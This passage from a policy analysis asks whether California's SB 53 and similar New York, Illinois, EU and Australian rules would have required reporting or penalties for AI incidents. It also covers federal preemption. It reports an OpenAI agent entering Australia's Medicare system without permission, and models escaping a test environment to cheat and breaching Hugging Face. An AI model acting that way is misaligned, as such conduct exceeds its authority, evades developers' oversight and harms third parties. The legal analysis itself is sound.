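The Medicare breach does not seem to fit any of these. Nothing indicates that it injured anyone, and breaching an outside website does not in itself deceive the developer. SB 53 therefore probably did not require a report, even though an agent had entered a foreign government's system on its own initiative. New York's and Illinois's laws use the same definition, so they probably would not have required one either, and a 72-hour deadline would have made no difference.

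The breach of Hugging Face in July is a closer case, because the models escaped a test environment to cheat. If OpenAI had not designed the test to provoke deception, the exception for evaluations would not apply. The state would still have to show that the models deceived OpenAI and that their behaviour revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute both points.

SB 1047's definition might have worked better because it did not require anyone to have been hurt. It covered incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, including those in which a model acted autonomously in ways no user had requested. OpenAI could still have argued that reading some health statistics did not increase the risk of a mass-casualty event. But an early warning system is most useful before anyone has died, and California's current definition mostly requires companies to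 report after someone has.

It is not publicly known whether OpenAI told California anyway. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services need not start publishing anonymised summaries until January 2027. The clearest missed report was the one the EU's AI Act required OpenAI to file after the May incident. Australia had no reporting duty specific to AI incidents. Its government has since accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, which include considering mandatory, time-limited reports of AI safety incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that new laws could begin in 2027.

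A deadline for developers would not have removed all the delay. Emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that officials in Canberra were also slow.

#### Would a rule on uses have covered it?

None of the application rules in the earlier cases would have covered the Medicare breach. Those rules apply to hiring, video recommendation and companion chatbots, whereas the agent was looking up statistics, a use legislators would have little reason to restrict. Adding government health services to a list of sensitive uses would not have helped either, because Services Australia, which runs the portal, was the victim of the breach and had not deployed the agent.

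Conduct rules come closer, since many countries make it a crime to enter a computer system without permission. But these laws were written for people, and prosecutors usually have to prove that someone knew or intended what happened. OpenAI says the breach was unintentional. Bot Mutiny reports that the Australian review therefore also raised the option of a "failure to prevent" offence. Under Australia's existing offence of this kind for foreign bribery, a company can be guilty if someone acting for it paid a bribe, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent this. An equivalent for AI agents would resemble management-based regulation with a criminal penalty, and would apply whatever task the agent was doing.

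A rule on developers has the same advantage, and SB 53 may be relevant even if the breach was not a reportable incident. OpenAI has to explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. If OpenAI failed to carry out monitoring it had promised in the framework, the attorney general could seek a penalty without proving that anyone was hurt. Such a case would depend on how specific the promise was.

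### Enforcement so far

It is too early to judge how well the three states enforce their laws. New York's and Illinois's do not apply until January 2027. California's has applied for eleven months, but much of the information collected under it is confidential, including incident reports, assessments of internal use and reports from employees. Each year from January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised information about the employees' reports, and the emergency office must publish a summary of incidents. These publications will at least show whether developers report anything under such a narrow definition.

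The published frameworks are easier to check, and a developer that failed to publish one would be an obvious target for enforcement. But a $1 million fine is negligible for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, let alone for OpenAI. The laws probably influence developers more through embarrassment, whistleblowers and the chance that a broken commitment will be raised in a lawsuit. The outcome of California's case against the OpenAI Foundation, which relies on existing law, could matter more to developers than the penalties in SB 53.

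### Federal efforts to override state laws

The federal government could also block the three laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. But in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". Hochul signed the RAISE Act little more than a week later (PYMNTS, *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks*, 2026).

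An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. To remove one, the administration has to persuade a court that the statute conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law, or persuade Congress to pass a law that overrides it. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Trump can still veto what they pass, so a federal law that replaces the state ones will need Trump's support as well as theirs, unless two-thirds of each house vote to override his veto. SB 53 remained in force in early December.

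The main argument in the order is that companies would face "50 discordant" sets of rules. That worry is reasonable for state laws on AI used in important decisions, which differ widely and affect many businesses. It is weaker for the laws on frontier developers, because New York and Illinois copied California's and the few companies covered can afford to comply. Pritzker told reporters, including the Daily Herald, that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation.

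The states have also prepared for that possibility. All three laws let a developer meet its incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule, once the state has approved that rule as a substitute. New York would still require copies of the reports. Illinois will accept a federal rule only if it also requires independent audits, so a national law that required only published frameworks would not qualify. Congress could override that condition, but only by saying so expressly or passing a law that plainly conflicts with it.
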